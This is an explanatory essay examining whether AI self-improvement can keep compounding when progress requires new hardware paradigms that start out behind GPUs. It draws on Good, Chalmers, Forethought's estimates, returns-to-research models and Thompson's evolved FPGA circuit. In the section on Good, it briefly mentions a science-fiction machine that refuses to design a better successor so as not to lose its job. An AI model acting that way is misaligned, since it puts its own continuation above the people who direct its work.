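# Can AI self-improvement compound if the AI must first discover new hardware or design paradigms?

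## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. The gains compound if each round increases the capacity to make further improvements. One argument against expecting this to last long is that an AI may reach the limits of its present kind of hardware and software. To improve further, it would have to invent a different kind of machine, and new kinds of machine usually start out worse than the old ones.

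Suppose an AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the work of training and running AI today), and neither the chips nor the AI's software can be improved much further. The AI designs an optical computer, which calculates with light instead of electric currents. The first version does a thousandth of the AI work that a GPU does for the same money. The AI then makes the design ten times better, but the optical computer is still a hundred times worse than a GPU, so the AI stays on GPUs and begins the next version no more capable than before. A second tenfold gain doesn't make the AI more capable either. After a third, the optical computer matches the GPU, and only improvements beyond that point can make the AI more capable. By contrast, if the AI's own GPU code is changed to run 10% faster, the AI benefits as soon as engineers install the code.

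A few terms let us state the case generally. A paradigm is a basic way of building computers or AI, within which engineers refine designs. Digital silicon chips and trained neural networks are both examples. The incumbent is the paradigm of the best current AI systems, and its headroom is how much it can still improve before it reaches a limit. Parity is the point at which a system built in the new paradigm does the incumbent's AI work as well for the same cost. Transfer is how far improvements or know-how gained in one paradigm remain useful in another. It can run in either direction. What the AI learned on silicon might give the optical computer a better start, and what it learns from the optical computer might, with luck, improve a GPU.

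### Good's explosion and the three feedback loops

The expectation that self-improvement compounds goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

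Good expected this to happen on a different kind of computer from those of the day. Good wrote that the brain works in parallel to an extent "out of all proportion to any existing computer", and guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would also be "ultraparallel", perhaps an artificial neural network whose units connect by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Good declined to guess the principles of later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would devise them. The argument therefore included a change of paradigm from the start, but it makes no allowance for a period in which the new principles do worse than the old. Good also mentioned a science-fiction machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That works when each new piece improves the machine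 immediately, which an optical computer with a thousandth of a GPU's value would not do.

Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than others. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The broader sense is more useful here because part of the dispute is whether humans or AI will supply the next paradigm. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an AI that builds a better successor from one that changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. Building a successor is enough for Good's explosion. The objection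 applies to this case too, because a machine a thousand times behind cannot run a better successor at any sensible cost.

Recent work splits Good's single loop into several. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other techniques, which yield better AI. The main delay is the three months or so that it takes to train a new leading model.
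- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories turns out better chips. New technology has to enter the factories and a stock of new chips has to come off the line, which takes many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and a new factory takes years.

The need for a new paradigm applies most obviously to chip technology, though it could also arise in software if trained neural networks reached a limit of their own. Chip production hardly depends on it. More factories making today's chips would still give AI more computing power, so growth in the number of chips could continue while optical computers caught up. The many months that Forethought allows for chip technology are for getting an improvement into factories and producing the new chips. Any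 years in which the new kind of chip is worse than existing ones would be added to those months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a 1985 toy model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs take over the work of keeping chip speeds doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs doing this work then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This result depends on each doubling reaching the chips that the AIs themselves run on. The same work lists practical obstacles, including the time it takes to produce a new generation of faster chips, especially when that requires a novel method.

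### The premises

The objection has no canonical statement. Its parts lie scattered through work on the intelligence explosion, and the following is a reconstruction.

1. The incumbent has limited headroom. Better software and better chips of the present kind bring gains only up to some limit, and what matters is how far off the limit is. Forethought's rough figure for chips, to give one, is a factor of a hundred within the current paradigm and a million in all.
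2. Going further needs a new paradigm. This is false if better algorithms or simply more chips of the old kind would do instead, so it comes down to whether a self-improving AI would need new hardware at all.
3. The AI must find the new paradigm. The evidence here is how AI systems search for chip designs today, whether any has yet found a paradigm as opposed to refining one, and how an AI could establish that a novel design works.
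4. The new paradigm starts out behind the incumbent. History can speak to this: how long have new computing technologies taken to catch up?
5. Until parity, gains in the new paradigm do not make the designer more capable. That is a question about transfer, and about why gains in one paradigm might fail to carry over to another.

The conclusion is that compounding pauses or stops once the incumbent paradigm has no room left to improve. Whether it pauses or stops depends on how waiting for a new paradigm to match the incumbent changes the growth of capability, and on what would happen once the new paradigm caught up.

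Progress continues under these premises, but later rounds don't get shorter. In the optical case, the new machine gets ten times better in every round. If a round takes a year, the machine reaches parity after three years. If each round instead doubled the designer's speed, the three rounds would take a year and nine months, fifteen months less. Over thirty rounds, the difference would be about 28 years.

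The last premise is also probably too simple. An optical device that is useless as a general computer might still beat a GPU at one operation that AI uses heavily, so the designer would benefit well before the device matched GPUs overall. The larger that operation's share of the AI's work, the more this weakens the conclusion.

### A pause or a stop

In the weak version of the argument, compounding pauses until the new paradigm catches up with the old one, then resumes. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a 2023 forum post, gives an early version of this picture. It treats AI progress as probably a series of S-curves, each steep at first and then flat. It forecast that generative AI's curve would flatten well short of superhuman ability, and that rapid progress would resume "for a while" after a break that might mean leaving large language models behind. One of its examples is chip design,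 which relies on software that needs a great deal of computing power. Better chips therefore speed up the design of chips, but this has not led to runaway progress because the manufacturing process sets a limit. The post has fast progress resuming once the break is made, but if a new paradigm starts behind the old one, there is a further flat stretch between finding the new curve and benefiting from it.

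The five premises do not establish the strong version of the argument, which is that compounding never resumes. A thousandfold gap only delays compounding if the designer keeps improving the new machine at some steady rate and the funding continues. For compounding to stop permanently, the AI would have to fail to find any workable paradigm, the new paradigm would have to run out of improvements before reaching parity, or its backers would have to give up on a machine that for years does nothing a GPU cannot do more cheaply. Compounding could also fade over several paradigms. If each has limited headroom and is harder to find than the last, the pauses could lengthen until the bursts of improvement between them hardly matter. Each of these outcomes is possible, but each needs separate evidence.

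It also matters who finds the paradigm. If human researchers have already supplied the optical computer, the AI only has to improve it from a thousandth of a GPU's performance to parity, which is a well-defined task with measurable progress. If the AI must find the paradigm, it first faces a search that isn't guaranteed to end, and it has to recognize a promising machine while every measurement shows that machine performing far worse than a GPU. So the argument holds at most in its weak version if humans supply the paradigm, but the strong version could hold if the AI must find it.

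There are reasons to think these are different abilities. The recent essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "paradigm-exploitation" from "paradigm-generation", which is the creation of new abstractions that then feed back into research. It argues that current systems look especially strong at exploitation, above all where feedback is dense and easy to read, and that it is less clear whether this strength carries over to generation. Anthropic's figures fit this distinction. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But people set the goal and the measure of success for this task in advance, and Anthropic still reports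 large gaps when the model has to choose its own goals.

Anthropic does not find this very worrying for the pace of progress. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the Transformer, the neural network design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from incremental work that AI now does well. The company describes a future in which the trend stalls and only a replacement for the Transformer would restart it, but considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. This is good evidence about progress while a paradigm still has room to improve, but weaker evidence about progress afterwards, because incremental work stops producing gains once that room is gone.

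### Extendible methods

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into premises, including a condition that bears directly on paradigms. He argued that human-level AI would soon lead to AI above the human level if its makers reach it by an "extendible method", meaning one that "can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce geniuses. Emulating a brain neuron by neuron might reach human level, but it is not extendible either, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original brain. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are more likely to be extendible, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm.

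The optical computer fits this definition awkwardly. It is very easy to improve, by a factor of ten each round, but the first three rounds don't produce a system more intelligent than the one already in use. It becomes extendible in Chalmers's sense only when it reaches parity. The GPU was extendible for years but no longer is, so an AI could have no extendible method until the optical computer catches up.

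The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough, because it only has to take AI from the human level to somewhat above it. Beyond that, Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On Chalmers's account, the thesis only has to hold within some class of systems whose members can always produce a better member of the same class. If the class is AI on digital silicon chips, improvement stops when silicon reaches its limits. If the class also includes optical machines, improvement may continue, but the next better system is many rounds of design away. The thesis concerns a system's capacity to create better systems and leaves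 open how long that takes, so someone can accept both the thesis and the weak version of the argument. The two conflict only if the pause before the next better system lasts longer than the "decades" that Chalmers allowed for each step.

Chalmers expected systems to keep finding new and better methods as they become more intelligent, rather than rely on one method throughout. Nor must they advance only by "hill-climbing", in small steps that each bring an improvement, because a designer can also spot a better design that is far from the current one and move straight to it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly suggests that self-improvement may itself overcome a paradigm's limits, if sufficiently capable systems find new abstractions and architectures. The essay expects a version of this within the coming decade, at first with researchers and AI agents working together on problems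 that neither would solve alone.

This is a strong answer to the claim that an AI could never find a new paradigm. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the delay between finding one and benefiting from it, since a paradigm with more potential may perform poorly at first. It still helps somewhat with the delay, because an AI that reaches the limits of silicon keeps everything it gained on the way. Suppose AI designers had become a thousand times as productive as human ones by then. They could do thirty years of human design work in about eleven days, although the time needed to make and test each prototype would not shrink in proportion. If the limits of silicon are close, AI designers will reach them with little more ability than human engineers have now, and the delay will be correspondingly long.

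## Would a self-improving AI need new hardware at all?

Whether an AI would ever need the optical computer depends on how much GPUs and their software can still improve, and on whether the AI would get near the limits of that improvement before progress slowed for other reasons.

### How much room is left

Software seems to have the most room for improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by about 12 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, then still hypothetical, would take 10²⁹ operations, assuming that the step up from GPT-4 would be as large as the step from GPT-2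 to GPT-4. If an operation is equally useful in both, AI training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which gives five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because software could learn more efficiently than brains do, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and brains evolved without foresight. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought's companion piece on the three feedback loops gives 13 in the summary and 12 in the main text, which suggests that the estimate is rough.

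Only the first five orders of magnitude are based on a learner that exists, the brain. Even those assume that a GPU could run the brain's methods as efficiently as it runs today's networks. If the brain owes part of its efficiency to its physical make-up, then some of the headroom attributed to software depends on hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, mentions a move to brain-like hardware as one way a paradigm shift might bring large gains in efficiency. Forethought also gives a single figure for software, without separating the gains possible with trained neural networks from those that would need a different approach. Like new hardware, a new software paradigm could start out behind the existing one, though it would run on existing chips.

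For chips, Forethought separates the gains possible within the current paradigm from those beyond it. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips can become about 200 times more energy-efficient within the current paradigm. The ceiling beyond that comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1 has entropy k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the cell puts it in one known state, with zero entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T adds Q/T to the entropy of the surroundings, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule is therefore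 enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

To compare this with a chip, we need to know how many bits each arithmetic operation erases. Forethought assumes about 10. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and its intermediate steps erase a few more. At 10 bits per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought's figure for AI chips in early 2025 was about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If the best achievable design had to erase 100 bits per operation, the gap would shrink to 5.5 orders. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit.

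The other source of growth Forethought considers is making more chips. It estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could use a share 100 times larger, while solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture about 3,000 times. Multiplying the two gives a potential increase of about 300,000 times.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | New kind of chip required? |
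|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 (range 9–15) | No, if digital chips can run it efficiently |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 | No |
| Chips beyond the present kind, up to Landauer's limit | about 4 more | Yes |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | No |

On these figures, a new kind of chip accounts for about 4 of the 23 orders of magnitude available, so most of the growth could happen without one. Forethought equates the 12 orders from software with about four jumps in capability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between effective compute and capability continues. On the same scale, the four orders that need new chips would be a useful gain, equal to a little more than one jump.

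### Can software improve fast enough on the same chips?

Even with twelve orders of magnitude of headroom, an AI could get stuck after three if each gain takes far more work than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

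Their answer depends on the "returns to research", meaning how many times software quality doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the one after takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers and lasts a month and a half, and later doublings are shorter still. In this toy model, the times add up to eight months, by which point efficiency would be infinite if there were no physical limits.

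If the returns are r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Researchers measure r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson report an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also report central estimates from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Their own guess for AI software was 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 to allow for the fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought uses this estimate in its analysis of the feedback loops, and therefore puts the chance that software progress would accelerate on its own at about 50%.

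The range matters more than the central figure. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If returns stay at 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the 40 doublings that make up 12 orders of magnitude take about nine months. If returns stay at 0.7, three orders of magnitude take about four and a half years and six take about ninety. So software gains on existing hardware can run out in two ways. In the fast case, the AI reaches the limits of software, probably after becoming enormously more capable. In the slow case, the limits are still far off, but further progress takes so much work that new hardware looks attractive anyway.

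### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to the fast case is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. The historical data all come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the added computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A million AI researchers without enough chips to test their ideas could spend most of their time waiting.

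Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If a laptop could train a model as large as GPT-3, every researcher could do it. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also choose experiments better, catch bugs before running them, and stop a run once its result was clear. Better software can also shorten the training of each new model, which takes months. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, developers can make the model ten times larger and still finish in a third of the time.

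Whether these replies are enough depends on how well extra research labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues take more seriously a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times). That suggests some better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to exploit them. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability eventually stops rising if compute stays fixed, however good the algorithms get. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in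 which researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If chips had stopped improving, researchers would have looked for other kinds of algorithms.

The compute bottleneck is a good reason to doubt an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but a weaker reason to think AI needs a new kind of chip, because more GPUs would also relieve it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output and part of that output pays for more computing power. That computing power can come from ordinary chips. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the feedback loops in such models add together, so progress can accelerate even when the software loop would die out alone.

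### The latest estimates

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated how strong the software loop was by mid-2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so the returns to research are about one. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, those 6.5 points would also have to raise research effort about 2.7 times, or roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

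The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup. The authors think that estimate is too high, but even a fourfold speedup over 16 points is only about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the feedback was getting stronger. In a note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham add that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

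The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of how fast efficiency improves. The estimate that it triples each year is from 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues also list one from February 2026 of a tenfold gain per year. With the newer estimate, if research effort were still only tripling, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, so the available data can't settle whether the threshold has been passed.

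Returns above one today might not last, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its software that are easy to test and then has to wait for the rest. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs on a GPU already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, it can get at most twice as fast.

### Thorstad's critique

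In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that expectations of an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug research, for example, produced more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepts that this need not stop AI from going somewhat beyond present knowledge. But the singularity hypothesis requires repeated self-improvement, and over many rounds a small decline in research productivity becomes a large one.

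The returns to research already account for this decline. With returns of 1.2, each doubling of software still takes about 1.8 times as much work as the one before, and progress accelerates only because the number of AI researchers doubles too. Thorstad's point is a stronger objection to assuming that returns will stay at 1.2, because historical estimates cover only the progress researchers have already made. Eth and Davidson agree that returns must fall to zero at the physical limit, and that nobody knows how early the fall would begin.

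Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the job gets only ten times faster. The argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on which tasks resist being sped up and for how long. Epoch AI has done and read empirical work on the question. Its article *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it automated all AI research, because the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

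Thorstad also objects that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Circuits had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Self-improvement, though, depends on how much more research an AI can do after each gain, and a few points on a linear scale might add a lot or very little. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this, and their figure of 9% is below their threshold of 15% per point, which gives Thorstad some support for now.

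If Thorstad is right, progress on GPUs will slow down early, and an AI would need new hardware sooner. That hardware would also be hard to develop, since ideas for new kinds of hardware presumably get harder to find as well.

### How far silicon is slowing

Software aside, the current paradigm depends on silicon, where progress is clearly slowing. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a smaller length in nanometers, and each one used to fit roughly twice as many transistors in the same area. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) cites an analysis of the three steps from 12 to 3 nanometers. Three doublings should have given a factor of eight, but the actual gain for transformers was at most 2.9. New generations also now take three to four years to arrive, up from 18 to 24 months.

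The figures for transistor density are similar. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) listed gains of 74–88% per step for TSMC, the leading maker of AI chips, down to its 5-nanometer generation, then 30% and a little over 10% for the next two steps. On-chip memory has improved less, with density rising only about 13% in the step from 7 to 5 nanometers, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design for running language models. Much of the time needed to run a language model goes to moving stored numbers around, so faster arithmetic alone may not speed it up much.

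But smaller transistors are only one way to improve a silicon chip. When Google moved from the third to the fourth version of its TPU, a chip built for AI, performance per watt rose 2.7-fold, and *TPU v4* (2023) attributes about 40% of the gain to manufacturing technology and the rest to better design. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, reports that specialized 12-nanometer chips can outperform general-purpose 7-nanometer chips by 2.5 times at running AI models. So digital silicon could keep improving as shrinking slows, but further gains will have to come increasingly from design, specialization and the packaging that connects chips to memory.

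The slowdown has happened despite an increase in research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took around 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses this as a prime example of falling research productivity.

Genewein and colleagues reply that an 18-fold increase in researchers is easy to get if the researchers are AI systems. A company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies in a little over a year. They add that more copies would supply only the thinking, and that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect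 data. Thorstad had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that the problem itself makes ideas harder to find, whoever works on it. Both points can hold, so what matters is whether the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty.

The history of chip research is encouraging. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of transistors. This is in line with the returns Eth and Davidson report, about 5 for GPUs and 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though they warn that these may be too high. Returns to chip research can therefore be far above one despite the 18-fold rise in effort that makes it look hopeless.

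However, cheap artificial researchers would mostly help silicon reach its limits sooner. A 200-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings. If each doubling of all the chip research ever done kept yielding about five doublings of improvement, fewer than two more doublings of research would use it up. Returns will probably fall before then, and factories can't adopt new designs as fast as an AI can produce them, so reaching the limits would take longer than this implies.

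### If software has a long way to go

When the AI would need new hardware therefore depends mainly on software, and it differs across three scenarios that Forethought considers fairly plausible. In the "bumpy" scenario, AI-driven software progress is rapid but slows after about three orders of magnitude. The AI would then turn to chips fairly early, use up the remaining improvements in silicon, and have to develop new hardware to match silicon with only a modest advantage over human engineers. In the "rapid" scenario, software gains six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and manufacturing. New hardware is then needed late, when the AI designing it is far more capable. In the "gradual" scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough, and progress accelerates only once AI and robots also build the factories. Making more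 chips of the existing kind could sustain that progress for a long time.

An AI might never need a new kind of chip if software, better silicon and more factories could improve it as much as anyone wanted. It might build one anyway, because an optical computer that did the same work with a ten-thousandth of the electricity would be worth having long before GPUs stopped improving. Self-improvement need not pause in that case, since the AI could keep getting better on GPUs while it developed the optical computer to match them.

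The drawback is that every improvement to GPU software would raise the performance the optical computer needs to match GPUs, unless the same software runs equally well on both.

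## Why might gains in one paradigm fail to carry over to another?

Only some of what an AI gains by working on GPUs would carry over to an optical computer. The gains fall into three kinds. The first is specific designs, such as a faster kernel (a small program that performs one operation on a chip). The second is know-how about the paradigm, such as which circuit layouts overheat and which shortcuts never work. The third is general research ability, which covers choosing experiments, spotting mistakes and deciding what to try next.

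Specific designs should transfer least. A fast GPU kernel divides its work to suit the GPU's memory and arithmetic units, and an optical computer has different ones. Designs less tied to the hardware are exceptions, since a training method that needs less data should help on any machine that can run it. Know-how should transfer in part. Experience in testing complicated chips would probably help in building an optical computer, though knowledge of how current leaks through a transistor would not. General research ability should transfer almost completely, because little of it is specific to chips.

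Transfer from the optical computer back to GPUs matters more for compounding, because the AI runs on GPUs until the optical computer matches them. The argument against compounding is therefore strong for specific designs, such as a better optical circuit, but weak for general research ability. If work on optics makes the AI a better researcher, it keeps that ability while running on GPUs, and the next round of research benefits immediately. But this improvement wouldn't happen automatically. Developers would probably have to train the AI on records of the work, and it is unclear how much general ability it would gain from one hardware project.

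### A circuit that depended on its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) shows how closely a design can fit the hardware on which a search finds it. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The algorithm could use 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock to time the tones with, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

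The algorithm started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. It loaded each one onto the real chip, scored it for five seconds, and bred the next generation from the better ones with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson could fix 68 of the 100 cells at constant values without affecting the result. Some of the other 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them too. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Human engineers normally design such effects out. Digital design treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 and ignores the physics in between, which is why the same design works on millions of chips.

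Thompson then loaded the best circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model, and it never worked in simulation or when rebuilt from separate components.

This result is often cited as an example of optimized designs transferring poorly, but the recovery matters as much as the loss of performance. At five seconds per trial, the 100 generations of recovery take about seven hours, compared with more than a week and a half for the original 4,100. The old design was a good starting point, and the search method worked just as well in the new location. Moving to an optical computer would be a far bigger change, because it has no such cells to configure. The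 design would be worthless there, and only the method would carry over.

Thompson proposed making future circuits more portable by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A search keeps whatever works under the test conditions, so more varied tests should produce designs that depend less on any one chip. These circuits would probably lose some performance, since they could no longer use effects that only one chip has.

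### When expertise discourages switching

Expertise in silicon might also discourage an AI from switching to other hardware. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models an agent that gets better at a technology by using it and loses some of that expertise when it switches to a better one. Karp and Lee restate the model compactly in a reply, *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology* (2000).

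Each technology in the model has a best setting, like the right temperature for a furnace, which the agent doesn't know exactly. The further the agent's choice is from the best setting, the less it produces. Its expected output in each round is

gⁿ × (1 − u − s)

Here n is the number of the technology, counting the present one as 0, and g is how many times better each technology is than the one before. The variance u measures the agent's uncertainty about the best setting, and the variance s measures random variation that practice can't remove. Practice shrinks u, but even a perfect expert can't produce more than gⁿ × (1 − s). Growth on any one technology is therefore limited, and long-run growth requires switching technologies. Jovanovic and Nyarko similarly traced long-run productivity growth to invention in an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning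 Curves* (1995), because gains on any single process are probably bounded.

When the agent moves up to the next technology, its uncertainty changes from u to a × u + d, where a is the share of its old uncertainty that carries over and d is the new uncertainty that the switch adds. An expert starts with almost no uncertainty, so the switch can remove very little and still adds d.

Suppose each technology is 20% better than the last (g = 1.2), s is 0.1, a is 0.5 and d is 0.2. An expert with no uncertainty produces 0.90 on the old technology. Switching raises its uncertainty to 0.2, so it produces 1.2 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.84. The table compares this expert with a novice whose uncertainty on the old technology is 0.3. The last column allows for one round of practice, which adds 1/s to 1/u.

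| Agent | Output if it stays | First round after switching | Second round after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Novice | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

If both agents consider only the current round, only the novice ever switches. One round later the novice produces 0.99 and overtakes the expert, who stays at 0.90. As a possible historical parallel, Karp and Lee mention some industries in Europe and Japan that lost their factories in the Second World War, rebuilt with the latest technology and eventually overtook established competitors elsewhere.

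An expert loses more expertise when it makes a bigger leap. If it skipped a technology, its uncertainty would rise to 0.3 instead of 0.2. But with these numbers, the loss levels off at 0.4 while the potential of later technologies keeps growing, so a long enough leap would bring an immediate gain. Karp and Lee's version rules this out by allowing only one step per round.

The main objection is that an expert in this example should switch if they look two rounds ahead. Switching loses 0.06 in the first round but gains 0.10 in the second and eventually 0.18 in every round. Karp and Lee proved that overtaking can still happen if agents care a little about the future, but never if they are patient enough.

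Several of the model's other assumptions don't hold for an AI. The model has a single agent, which must give up the old technology to learn the new one. An AI can run many copies of itself, so 99% of them could keep improving GPU software while 1% learned optics, which would reduce current output by about 1%. The agent in the model also learns only by using a technology, whereas an AI can read documentation, run simulations and share what one copy learns with all the others. But every copy would start out equally ignorant of optics, probably with the same unhelpful habits from silicon.

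Impatience is harder to rule out, because the people paying for the hardware decide how long to wait. A company in a close race might put every copy of its AI to work on GPUs even if the AI recommended otherwise. The model also leaves out the optical computer's main problem, which is that an early version would do a thousandth of a GPU's work per dollar even with an expert using it. In the model, output drops after a switch because the user is inexperienced, and a round of practice more than makes up for the drop. The optical computer's backers would therefore need far more patience than the expert in the table.

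### The hardware lottery

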